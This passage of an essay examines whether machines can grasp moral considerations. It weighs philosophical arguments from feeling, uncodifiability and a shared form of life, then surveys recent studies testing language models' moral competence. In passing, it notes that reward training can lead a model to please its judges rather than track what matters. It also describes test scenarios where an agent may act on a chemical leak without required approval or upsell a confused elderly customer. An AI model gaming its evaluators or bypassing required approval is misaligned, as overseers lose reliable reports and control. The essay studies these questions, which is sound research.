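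Rodogno's argument applies to more cases than Véliz's. Mr Hale, the deaf patient who never gets a cancelled slot, may not be upset, since he doesn't know the slots exist. Offering them by phone wrongs him mainly by being unfair, and it seems possible to understand unfairness without knowing what toothache is like. Véliz could answer that fairness matters in a clinic only because illness hurts. That may be true, but it is harder to believe that fairness in a spelling competition matters only because of pain.

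Semler rejects both arguments. The blind woman may miss a few inferences, but denying her the concept of red for that reason sets too high a standard. Semler compares her with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about the world but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she could already think about red. Semler adds that the blind woman can learn the connections that Rodogno says are unavailable to her. She can find out that blue calms people, read about the brain mechanisms involved, and work out that red may be associated with anger because of fire and blood.

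The strength of this reply depends on what she can do with what she learns. If she only memorises that blue is calming, she is like the clerk with the inspector's letter, and could not judge a shade that nobody had described to her. If she can guess at new shades and is usually right, she seems to be missing only the experience itself. Rodogno's claim then becomes a prediction that people or machines without the relevant feelings will eventually misapply the concept of wrongness. The prediction may be correct, but Semler objects that nobody should assume it.

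Semler points out that people rarely use their own pain to think about other people's. A nurse who isn't in pain can decide which patient needs morphine first by using what Semler calls the third-personal concept of pain. This includes the facts that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. An agent that lacked only the felt part of the concept would know all this, and Semler thinks that is enough to know what one's obligations are. People also understand much that they have never felt. They know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody can imagine what that is like for the octopus. And a man who says he can't understand what women put up with at work because he has never been one is making a poor excuse.

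Psychologists and philosophers distinguish *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from *affective empathy*, feeling it along with them. Aaltola argues that moral agency requires affective empathy, because psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it, or may behave badly because they are generally poor at governing themselves. The studies of psychopaths support Semler here, since any deficits they found in moral judgment were subtle. Véliz adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, but callousness may have more to do with how people respond to suffering than with whether they see that it matters.

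#### What a defender can still maintain

Semler admits that all of the examples involve people who have felt something, and that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness. Véliz claimed only that a moral agent needs a little feeling to start from. The octopus example could even support her claim, because people may understand the octopus by extrapolating from their own pain, and an agent that had never felt pain would need a different starting point.

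Another possible argument concerns why pain is bad. An unfeeling agent can say that people in pain want it to stop, but people want many things to stop, such as car alarms, and most of these aren't bad in the way that a kidney stone is. The agent could rank wants by their strength and would probably judge most cases correctly. Someone who has had a kidney stone would say instead that it is bad because of what it feels like. If that is right, an unfeeling agent can only repeat the explanation on that person's authority. In Hills's terms, it would know that causing pain is wrong, and might know why, but would only partly understand the reason.

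Semler asks defenders of the argument from feeling to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough for understanding wrongness, and how having felt pain helps a person understand morality more broadly. The kidney stone example gives them a decent answer to the first question but not the second, because knowing how a kidney stone feels doesn't help anyone see what is wrong with breaking a promise to someone who has since died. So the argument supports, at most, a narrower conclusion than Véliz's. A machine that felt nothing would have a limited grasp of why suffering matters, but it could understand fairness as well as anyone. Whether that limited grasp is enough depends on the standard for moral understanding, and the standard most adults meet is modest.

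Some of this disagreement is about what it means to grasp a moral consideration. By definition, a zombie can do everything a person can, including everything on Hills's list. Anyone who thinks the list is complete must therefore say that the zombie understands why cruelty is wrong. Véliz thinks it doesn't, so she must think that understanding involves more than abilities. Neither side can use the zombie to convince the other, because each side's view of the zombie depends on what it already takes understanding to be.

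The claim that machines feel nothing is also not certain. Véliz says that she can't prove it, any more than she could prove it about rocks, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that one can only program it differently. This has dated, because language models now often change their answers when people argue with them, though it remains an open question whether the quality of the reasons has anything to do with it. Véliz also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let their builders escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it isn't evidence about what a machine understands.

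### The argument from uncodifiability

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) were writing about weapons that select and attack targets without a person in control. They wanted an objection that better engineering could never remove, and they built it on McDowell's view that morality is uncodifiable. Slightly rearranged from the version in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), the argument is:

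1. Nobody can turn good moral judgment into a complete set of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise good moral judgment.

If they are right, they say, their claims hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

They focus mostly on the claim about morality. Besides McDowell, they cite Jonathan Dancy, who holds that people make moral judgments case by case rather than from general principles. They leave open what moral judgment requires. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and verdicts on cases until the two agree, and they think no programmed computer could have any of these.

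They say much less about machines. They rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the claim that computers only follow rules. He argued that a computer needs a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could capture the unspoken know-how behind human decisions. This was true of many programs, but, as Philosophical Disquisitions objects, it doesn't fit a machine that learns. A programmer can give a machine a method for generalising from many cases without writing down a single moral principle. Language models learn in much this way. If the clinic's agent runs on one, it can say something sensible about leaving a message for a deaf patient at his daughter's shop, even though no programmer wrote an instruction about daughters or shops.

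The argument that machines can only follow rules, and so cannot grasp moral considerations, seems sound only if "rule" changes meaning partway through. A rule can be a moral instruction that a person could read and apply, like the lines in the handbook that Colin followed at the clinic. McDowell gives good grounds for doubting that any list of such rules could be complete, but a trained network doesn't work from such a list, so it isn't true that machines can only follow rules in this sense. The agent is still a computer program, and every step it takes is rule-governed arithmetic. If every multiplication counts as a rule, machines do only follow rules, but then the argument has to claim that no calculation, however long and however many adjustable numbers it uses, could match the judgment of a good person. McDowell's examples come nowhere near showing that. If a big enough computer could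 also calculate what goes on in a brain, the claim would rule out good people as well.

One could try to rescue the codifiability argument by imagining a clerk who does all of the network's arithmetic by hand. Given enough paper and time, he could arrive at a wise decision about Mr Hale without understanding any of it. This is a moral version of John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, though he doesn't know the language. The thought experiment may show that calculating isn't the same as grasping, though a common answer to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system and any understanding belongs to the whole. Either way, this is no longer an argument about codifiability, because it would apply just as well if all of morality could be written down as a few short rules.

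Semler makes the related point that any problem with codifying morality lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Véliz treats codification and consciousness as connected. She thinks instructions can at best be proxies for moral reasons, and gives the example of a programmer who tells a machine never to make people cry. The machine then won't vaccinate children. The programmer can add exceptions for vaccinations and for later surprises, but the machine will still be following a proxy. This is convincing as an account of hand-written instructions. The worry with a machine that learns is that nobody chose the proxy or knows what it is.

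Even if the argument from uncodifiability is sound, it doesn't show that people should make the decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with good moral judgment who is slow, misreads what he sees, and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take such cases seriously and rely instead on a separate claim, that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

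### Graff on machines that learn

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, addresses learning machines directly. He asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing across a wide range of situations, leaving aside whether it could be a full moral agent. This requires *moral sensitivity*, the practised skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Graff builds this account from the work of McDowell and several other philosophers influenced by Aristotle. One of them, Martha Nussbaum, explains why nobody could write the skill down as a set of rules. What a woman owes an old friend depends partly on their shared history, which no other friendship repeats, so no general rule could mention it.

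Graff first considers machines that apply fixed rules of the form F₁, …, Fₙ → A: if a situation has features F₁ to Fₙ, the machine does A. In his example, a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, and he refuses. Whether the robot should tell his family depends on whether he is fit to decide for himself, and also on the family, who may be overbearing. The designers could add the condition that the family be "appropriately concerned", but then they would need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show by how often they visit, by their tone of voice and in any number of other ways. People misjudge such things too, but Graff argues that a person who is told what she overlooked may become more perceptive in general, while adding a rule to the robot fixes only one kind of case.

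A network that learns from examples can pick out features for itself. In 2006 Guarini trained one on sixty college students' moral intuitions about a set of cases, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy. Graff objects, drawing on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 in an odd way, that any set of examples can be continued in endlessly many ways. People mostly settle on the same one because they have similar bodies and similar upbringings, and a network has neither. Its trainers also only label an act wrong, or wrong to some degree, whereas a parent says what was wrong with it and asks the child how she would have liked it.

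A robot trained like this might learn to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. When the shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, the robot stops him from buying those too, because it learned only to react to things shaped like bread. Image classifiers can fail in a similar way. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label a panda a gibbon, even if the network was very accurate on its training images.

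Graff doubts that more training examples would solve the problem, for two reasons. A picture contains all its features, but what matters in a moral situation may include sounds, faces and memories that the people involved share, and it is very hard to put all of that into a training example. Society also keeps changing, so a machine trained on the past will meet things its examples never covered, such as recreational drones. Graff allows that a learning machine might do the right thing as often as good people do, but he argues that nobody could know this beforehand, so nobody should rely on it.

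#### Whether the argument holds for language models

Graff mentions language models only briefly, as a sign that networks can learn some skills that resist codification, but they weaken his argument more than this suggests. They learn from text that contains many reasons as well as verdicts. In it, people explain why bread makes somebody ill, tell one another off, and ask how the other person would feel. It would be surprising if a current model, told to keep a patient off gluten, objected to a gluten-free loaf. Training by reward is closer to what Graff describes, since a model can learn to please the judges, much as his robot learned to react to the shape of bread.

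He also says that nobody can ask a network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view. People now routinely ask language models to do this. The manager can tell her agent to think about what the ring-round is like for Mr Hale, and it will give a relevant answer. But conversations don't usually change the model, so unless someone saves a note of the lesson, the agent will start next week without it.

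Graff's remark about shared memories is still partly persuasive. Doreen, the former receptionist, would have known that Mr Hale had fallen out with his daughter. The agent has only its records and what people tell it. Once told about the quarrel, it may well stop leaving messages at the daughter's shop, so the problem is partly that it lacks information, not moral concepts. But grasping moral considerations includes noticing them, and an agent that sees only records will notice less than Doreen did.

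Graff worries most that machines don't show the signs by which people recognise moral understanding in one another, such as giving the right reasons in the right tone of voice. Language models show many of these signs, which makes the signs weaker evidence of understanding. A colleague who says "I see your point" and goes quiet has probably seen it, but a model might produce the phrase whether or not it had understood anything. Graff's doubt about how a machine will respond to new cases therefore remains, but because the signs are unreliable in machines, not because they are missing. The obvious remedy is to test models on cases unlike any they have met, as researchers have begun to do.

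No number of correct answers will completely rule out Wittgenstein's doubt about either people or machines. Graff's argument is strong against a network that learned only from labelled cases. It also gives reason for caution about what language models have learned, but much weaker reason to think that they can't have learned to recognise what matters.

Graff accepts machines in some limited areas, mainly public decisions that ought to be impersonal. His example is deciding which patients to treat first in a disaster, which many hospitals already do with checklists and decision trees. He contrasts this with a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. Most had made innocent mistakes on their forms. Several politicians and journalists blamed the affair partly on officials having too little freedom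 to consider cases individually. The clinic's waiting list falls between these two examples, because a fixed rule about who has waited longest is probably a good idea, but somebody still has to notice that Mr Hale can't hear the phone.

### The argument from a shared form of life

In his 2026 dissertation, Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, goes further and denies that AI systems have moral reasons at all. In outline:

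1. An agent has moral reasons only if it shares our form of life.
2. No AI system that exists now, or may exist in the foreseeable future, shares it.
3. Therefore no such system has moral reasons.

Wittgenstein used the phrase *form of life* for the background of common reactions and practices that people rely on to make sense of one another. The philosopher Stanley Cavell's examples include what people find funny or outrageous, and when a remark is a rebuke. Graff traces some of it to biology and some to upbringing. A baby has to look where her mother points before her mother can teach her anything by pointing.

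It is possible to grasp a reason without having it. A historian may grasp why a medieval knight felt bound to avenge an insult, though she has no such reason herself. So even if a machine had no moral reasons of its own, it might still grasp the clinic manager's reasons.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who is stranded on Earth. TJ speaks English and gets along with people, but has a body quite unlike theirs, and scientists don't yet understand how it works. Semler uses the example to show that intuitions may fail in such a case, so people need a theory of moral agency. The example also challenges the argument from form of life, because it makes it easier to judge how much of a form of life an agent would need to share. Suppose TJ spends a few weeks in the clinic's waiting room and remarks that the man by the window never gets an early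 appointment. The manager explains that the man is deaf and that the agent offers slots by phone. TJ says that this is no way to decide who sees a doctor, and asks what happens to people who work nights. It would be strange to deny that TJ understands the moral problem just because it doesn't share the human sense of humour.

Graff could reply that TJ shares more with people than it seems to, since it presumably has needs and perhaps grew up among others of its kind who made promises and sometimes broke them. That seems fair, but then an agent needs to share only certain parts of the human form of life, and someone has to say which. If the important part is being able to suffer, the argument becomes Véliz's. If it is having grown up among others who corrected one's mistakes, a machine could have that too. Graff could also say that nobody can be sure TJ will judge the next case as people would.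 That would be a sensible worry in TJ's first month, but after ten years its colleagues would have much the same grounds for trusting it as they have for trusting one another.

A hypothetical robot brought up in a family is a harder case. Its makers design it to follow a pointing finger and watch faces, so that the parents can begin to teach it. For fifteen years they scold it for lying, take it to funerals and send it next door to apologise. By the end it distinguishes teasing from cruelty roughly as their daughter does, even in situations new to both of them. It shares her upbringing but not her biology, and Graff thinks that moral training draws on both.

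It is unclear what the biology the robot lacks would add. On McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein, no rule underneath people's shared reactions makes their judgments agree. If the robot's judgments also agree with the daughter's, it seems unfair to demand from the robot a deeper guarantee that nobody demands from her. Biology helps to explain how children come to share these reactions, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could produce them. In a passage that Graff quotes, Wittgenstein ascribes sensations only to a living human being and "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being", and the robot might qualify. A defender of the biological argument could still say that the robot feels nothing when the parents scold it and so never learns what scolding is for, but that is the argument from feeling again.

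Language models are further from human life than this robot. They have learned from many written apologies but have never had to apologise to a neighbour in person. They are a little like someone who knows a village only from its letters. He could predict who would take offence at what and understand a good deal about why, but it is much less clear that he has any reason to apologise to anyone there. Graff's conclusion is about having moral reasons, and it is more plausible for language models than the corresponding claim about grasping moral considerations.

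### Which machines the arguments cover

A complete simulation of a human brain would also be a machine, so it is a good test of whether each argument applies to all machines. Philosophical Disquisitions mentions brain emulation as another way to avoid having to write moral principles down. If engineers could copy Doreen's brain in every relevant detail and run the copy on a computer, nobody would have had to codify what she knows, so the argument from uncodifiability wouldn't apply. The copy would remember her childhood and react as she does, so it would be hard to say that it stands outside her form of life. The argument from feeling would apply only if the copy felt nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything.

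The argument from feeling is therefore the most general of the three. It covers every machine that feels nothing, whether its makers wrote rules for it, trained it or copied it from a brain. But it isn't an objection to all machines. Véliz allows that robots may one day have desires and values of their own, and says these would come from sentience, which might require some kind of body.

The argument from uncodifiability works only against computers that apply moral rules somebody has written, though Purves, Jenkins and Strawser meant it to cover all computers for all time. Graff's case against learning machines counts most against those that are given verdicts without the reasons for them. His argument from form of life applies to machines that have had no upbringing. These currently include language models, but a company could try to raise a robot in a family at any time, so the restriction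 to the "foreseeable future" may not hold for long.

None of this shows that any existing machine grasps moral considerations. Semler rejects the consciousness requirement and thinks an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, but concluded in January 2025 that existing systems, including language models, had no mental states and only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires. That conclusion applies only to the systems that existed then, and researchers could reach a different one about later systems without first settling whether machines can feel.

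## What tests of language models show about moral grasp

Many people prefer a language model's moral advice to another person's. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that they even prefer it to the ethics column in the *New York Times*. Their preference is weak evidence that the model grasps moral considerations. Colin got good advice from his handbook at the clinic for a year, even though a handbook can't grasp anything. Researchers have therefore begun to design tests that even a very good handbook would fail.

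### Performance and competence

May, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, set out in 2026 what such tests should look for. They distinguish *moral performance*, giving morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, giving those answers on the basis of the considerations that make them acceptable. Suppose two models both tell the clinic's manager to stop ringing everyone at once. The first bases its answer on the deaf patients, while the second has learned that when somebody describes a workplace rule at length and asks whether it is fair, the expected answer is no. They perform equally well, but the second isn't competent, and it would also advise her to scrap a good rule if she asked about it in the same way.

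Haas and colleagues see three difficulties in testing for competence, the most obvious of which is imitation. Models have been trained on nearly every published moral puzzle and people's responses to it, so a familiar puzzle mostly tests memory. The remedy is to write cases that look like familiar ones but differ morally. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one, in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This sounds like incest, but most of the usual objections to incest don't apply, so a model that raised them would be reacting to the resemblance.

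Tests are also difficult to design because moral considerations interact. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it is fine if the lie protects her surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A good test has to vary both kinds of detail and check that only the morally relevant kind changes the model's answer.

People who disagree about morality use the same language model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the model may therefore have to answer from several moral standpoints. If it recommends a quick burial to one family and a cremation to another, it could be inconsistent, or it could be responding to the fact that one family is Muslim and the other Hindu.

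Few tests have dealt with any of this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations and found that most used tidy, ready-made cases and scored the model's verdict, not its reasoning. May said in April 2026 that he didn't think current systems were morally competent, though future ones might be. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing competence, and their results are mixed.

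### Picking out what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divided moral judgment into five tasks. After reading a short story, each respondent listed its morally relevant features, said how much each one mattered, gave reasons, drew an overall conclusion, and named any further information worth having. The respondents were members of the public and six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Nearly six hundred other people then compared pairs of answers, without knowing who had written them, and chose the better one for each task.

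On twelve stories from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any task, and four did better at picking out the relevant features. The researchers then prepared twelve new stories without morally loaded words, in which irrelevant facts surrounded the relevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features of these stories, and no model did significantly better. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

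These differences are fairly small. The researchers gave each respondent a score β and set the human answers at zero. The chance that a judge prefers a respondent's answer to the human one is then e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o's best score on the old stories was 0.33, so judges would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at picking out features in the new stories, so judges would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time.

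The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers collected several for each story and kept the best. Professional philosophers, who responded only to the new stories, did no better than the public. Either training in ethics doesn't help with these tasks, or judges without that training couldn't recognize the benefit. It is also unclear why the models struggled with the new stories, which were unpublished, plainly worded and full of irrelevant detail. Any of these features could have made the stories harder.

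For *MoReBench* (2025), a larger test, Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had philosophers write a rubric for each, listing the points a good analysis should cover. The best models' analyses covered roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that nobody knows whether this is good or bad, since no philosopher had to write an analysis and have it marked against somebody else's rubric. They instead had the models write rubrics, as the philosophers had done.

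The models did much better at this. On 100 of the dilemmas, checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 83.6, 88.0 and 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers' checklists contained, while the same models' ordinary analyses scored between 68 and 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar had picked the dilemmas to favour the philosophers, but across eleven models they counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made.

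That ratio makes the models look more perceptive than they probably were. Most of their extra points were about how to reason well, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Among points about consequences, duties and rights, and people's roles, the models made 1,448 that the philosophers missed, and the philosophers made 1,330 that the models missed. This nearly even result is still impressive for the models.

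Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too narrow. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite any point that broke MoReBench's instruction to be general. This changed 44 per cent of the points and raised the average score of thirteen models from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original points were probably unfair, but the rewritten test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. The checklist task has the same problem, since the small Mistral 7B included more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

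Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models pick up a lot of moral knowledge from text. They may be right, but the result could also mean that general answers are enough to do well on the task. Somebody who had never thought about waiting lists could write "considers who might be left out" on a checklist for the clinic, and a generous marker would count it as covering the deaf patients. It is useful to know that someone is often left out, but recognising that Mr Hale is the one left out in this case takes much more.

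### Ignoring what doesn't matter

People's moral behaviour seems to depend partly on things that have nothing to do with morality. In some experiments, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question how much such experiments prove. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar weakness in models. Before asking a moral question, they gave the model a short, mildly emotional story about, for example, a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a bad smell.

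The models tested were three small ones (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) and one large one, GPT-4.1. On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Most of that drop came from the presence of any story at all, because an unpleasant story never lowered a model's probability by more than about 9 points compared with a neutral one. Mood mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

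Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made some of them worse. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before it answered made little difference. In one case it reasoned that the person in the story might now be in a bad mood, so it seems to have been predicting what somebody would do, though the question asked what to do. GPT-4.1 shifted less than the small models, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to larger models.

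In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested larger models with some of the same stories. They had AI models write 1,000 moral cases, ranging from quarrels between friends to the treatment of outsiders. They then added one of the stories, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added material. A separate program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical.

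The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model. Lists for two unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69, so the models were still writing about the same case. Clutter often changed how many features they listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did much worse. Some of its lists were no more alike than lists for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

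The test might miss a small but important change in the features a model lists. The program found the closest match for each feature and then averaged the scores. If a model lists ten features, repeats nine with matches of 0.88, and omits the tenth entirely, so that its closest match scores 0.60, the average is still 0.85. The missing feature could be that a patient can't hear the phone. Kilov and colleagues worry more about a model that gives the same vague list every time, which would look stable. Comparing unrelated cases should reveal this, because the model would give the same list for those too.

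A question's layout can affect a model's answer as much as the surrounding text does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply. People have similar biases, but it is hard to see how someone who had weighed two options could change her mind because of their labels.

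### Weighing one consideration against another

Researchers can study how models choose between competing moral considerations by giving them dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, which have already been put to people in 230 countries and territories. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models largely agree with people's overall preferences, but that their answers are nearly unanimous even where people are divided. If 60 per cent of people would save the younger pedestrian, a model that does so every time matches the majority, but its answers don't reflect the difficulty of the choice. How closely models agree with people also depends on the language of the prompt.

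Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ask for something more basic, which is that a model's choices fit some ranking. Suppose the clinic's agent has to do one of three things:

- A: leave a patient in pain overnight
- B: tell another patient's employer about her illness
- C: break a promise to a nurse about her holiday

If a model judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. This property, called *transitivity*, has to hold if wrongness comes in amounts, because if u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), where u is the amount of wrongness, then u(A) > u(C). If the model instead judges C worse than A, its judgments form a cycle, and no set of numbers can fit them. It also can't pick the least bad option, because whichever one it picks, it judges another to be less bad.

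An agent that does this may still see what is wrong with each option, but it can't have chosen by consulting one fixed ranking of them. An agent that passes may have a terrible ranking, or one unrelated to morality, such as alphabetical order.

Because a model's answers vary, Wasson and colleagues used three versions of the test. A model passes the lenient version if its answers match a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. The strict version requires a match at least nine times in ten. The third version allows the model to use one of several rankings at random each time, which might suit a model that has to represent people with different values.

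This last version is harder to pass than it sounds. Suppose the agent calls A worse than B 90 per cent of the time, B worse than C 90 per cent of the time, and A worse than C 60 per cent of the time. It passes the lenient version, because most of its judgments on each pair fit the ranking A, B, C. But it fails the last version, because no mixture of rankings could produce these figures. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the judgments "A is worse than B", "B is worse than C" and "C is worse than A", so in any mixture their percentages add up to at most 200. The agent calls C worse than A 40 per cent of the time, so its percentages add up to 90 + 90 + 40 = 220.

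The researchers showed GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok pairs of short descriptions, each of someone violating a principle such as fairness, loyalty or not hurting people physically. Each model judged twelve sets of pairs, sixty in all. Thirty-six sets passed the lenient version, thirteen passed the version with several rankings, and eight passed the strict version, six of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad.

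When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models then seemed to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, though none of its individual sets did. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to remove a bias, and psychologists do the same with people. But the averaged ranking won't help the manager much, because she asks her question once, in one order.

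Two features of the tests limit what these failures show. The models answered without reasoning first, and models that reason can reach different conclusions. Each set also contained wrongs of similar severity, so many of the pairs may have been hard to rank. A sensible person who thought two wrongs about equally bad might well lean towards whichever came first. This could account for many of the smaller changes, though it doesn't explain Grok's treatment of physical harm very well.

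In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a test he ran with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They wrote seven versions of a statement, each better than the last, as if a charity saved ten people, then twenty, then fifty. Asked directly, models put the versions in the right order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had models compare each version with an unrelated statement, expecting better versions to win more often. The best models scored only 70 to 80 per cent, and GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the usual training as an assistant, scored 10. So models often rank two outcomes correctly but don't apply that ranking consistently when they compare both with something else.

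#### Consistency when a model has to act

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models a role and a single decision to make. In one scenario, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In another, an agent monitoring a chemical leak can step in without the approval it is supposed to get. In the third, an agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about data or just send a link to the privacy policy. The researchers regarded either choice as defensible and looked only for four kinds of consistency:

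- *Stability*: rewording the scenario shouldn't change how often the model acts.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, its behaviour may shift in one direction but shouldn't go back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: it shouldn't act about half the time, as if tossing a coin.
- *Pareto viability*: if everyone involved wants the same thing and the rules allow it, the model should do it.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Averages over the three scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording caused the most striking failures. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted almost every time with one wording and almost never with another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.

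The models were much better at responding to the stakes. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when it cost the customer very little, and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half her pension. It is difficult to explain that drop without supposing that the model had picked up on something that matters. (A model that never changes its behaviour also counts as monotonic, so the high scores overall prove less than this one example does.)

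An agent could do very well on this test without grasping anything. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak. Libert and colleagues report that several of the smaller models made the same choice in that case however bad the leak became. Colin would also have scored well if his handbook had covered leaks. The researchers intend the four conditions as a minimum and warn that training models to meet them could make the models rigid. Decisiveness seems questionable even as a minimum condition. If both choices are defensible, an agent that sometimes makes one and sometimes the other is unpredictable, but it hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

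### Why the results disagree

Seth Lazar co-wrote both the pessimistic study of buried facts and the optimistic study of clutter. He now thinks the 2025 study was too small and that the length and style of an answer easily sway human judges. He also thinks that, on his group's test, picking out moral features in written cases "basically seems solved".

The wording of the cases is a reason to doubt this. For the 2025 study, the researchers removed morally loaded words, because verbs like "steal" and "lie" show a reader where to look. For the 2026 study, they scored each case with a dictionary of moral vocabulary and favored those with the highest scores. The newer models were therefore tracking features that the wording had already highlighted. They may also be good at finding such features in plain language, and giving them the 2025 stories would test this.

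Results also depend on what researchers measure. Shaw and colleagues used some of the same distracting stories as Kilov and colleagues but reached nearly opposite conclusions. Shaw's group measured what a model chose, while Kilov's measured which considerations it listed. Both could be right even about a single model, just as someone in a bad mood can list the same considerations as usual but weigh them differently.

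Lazar distinguishes *local* competence, reasoning well about one case, from *global* competence, judging many cases consistently with one another. Most of the good results show local competence, such as writing good checklists and sensible analyses of single dilemmas. Models do worse when researchers compare their answers across different wordings, orders or pairs. This makes sense if they learned from text, since most moral writing deals with one case at a time and people rarely check it against their earlier judgments.

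The models' age and size explain some of the disagreement, but it's hard to say how much. The models that struggled with buried facts date from 2024 and early 2025, and those most affected by distracting stories were small. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both much newer and larger, were among the models that changed their behaviour most when Libert and colleagues reworded a scenario. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or the models that followed it. Newer models could well be more consistent, particularly if they reason before answering, but good scores on single cases wouldn't be enough to show that.

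### Noticing without being asked

The tests give fairly good evidence about some parts of moral grasp. The larger models can apply a wide range of moral concepts, say which features of a written case matter, and give reasons that people find about as good as their own. These abilities overlap with several that Hills requires for moral understanding. It is less clear how firmly the models count those features as reasons, since the weight they give each feature can depend on wording and order.

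It's unclear how much this inconsistency should count against the models. If most adults have enough moral grasp for basic autonomy, a model shouldn't need to be more consistent than most adults. Wasson and colleagues note that people also reverse their moral choices when the order or framing changes, although earlier research found that people's moral judgments are generally transitive. Libert and colleagues had no human participants, so nobody knows how much rewording their scenarios would change people's choices. It would be surprising if rewording took many people from almost always acting to almost never acting.

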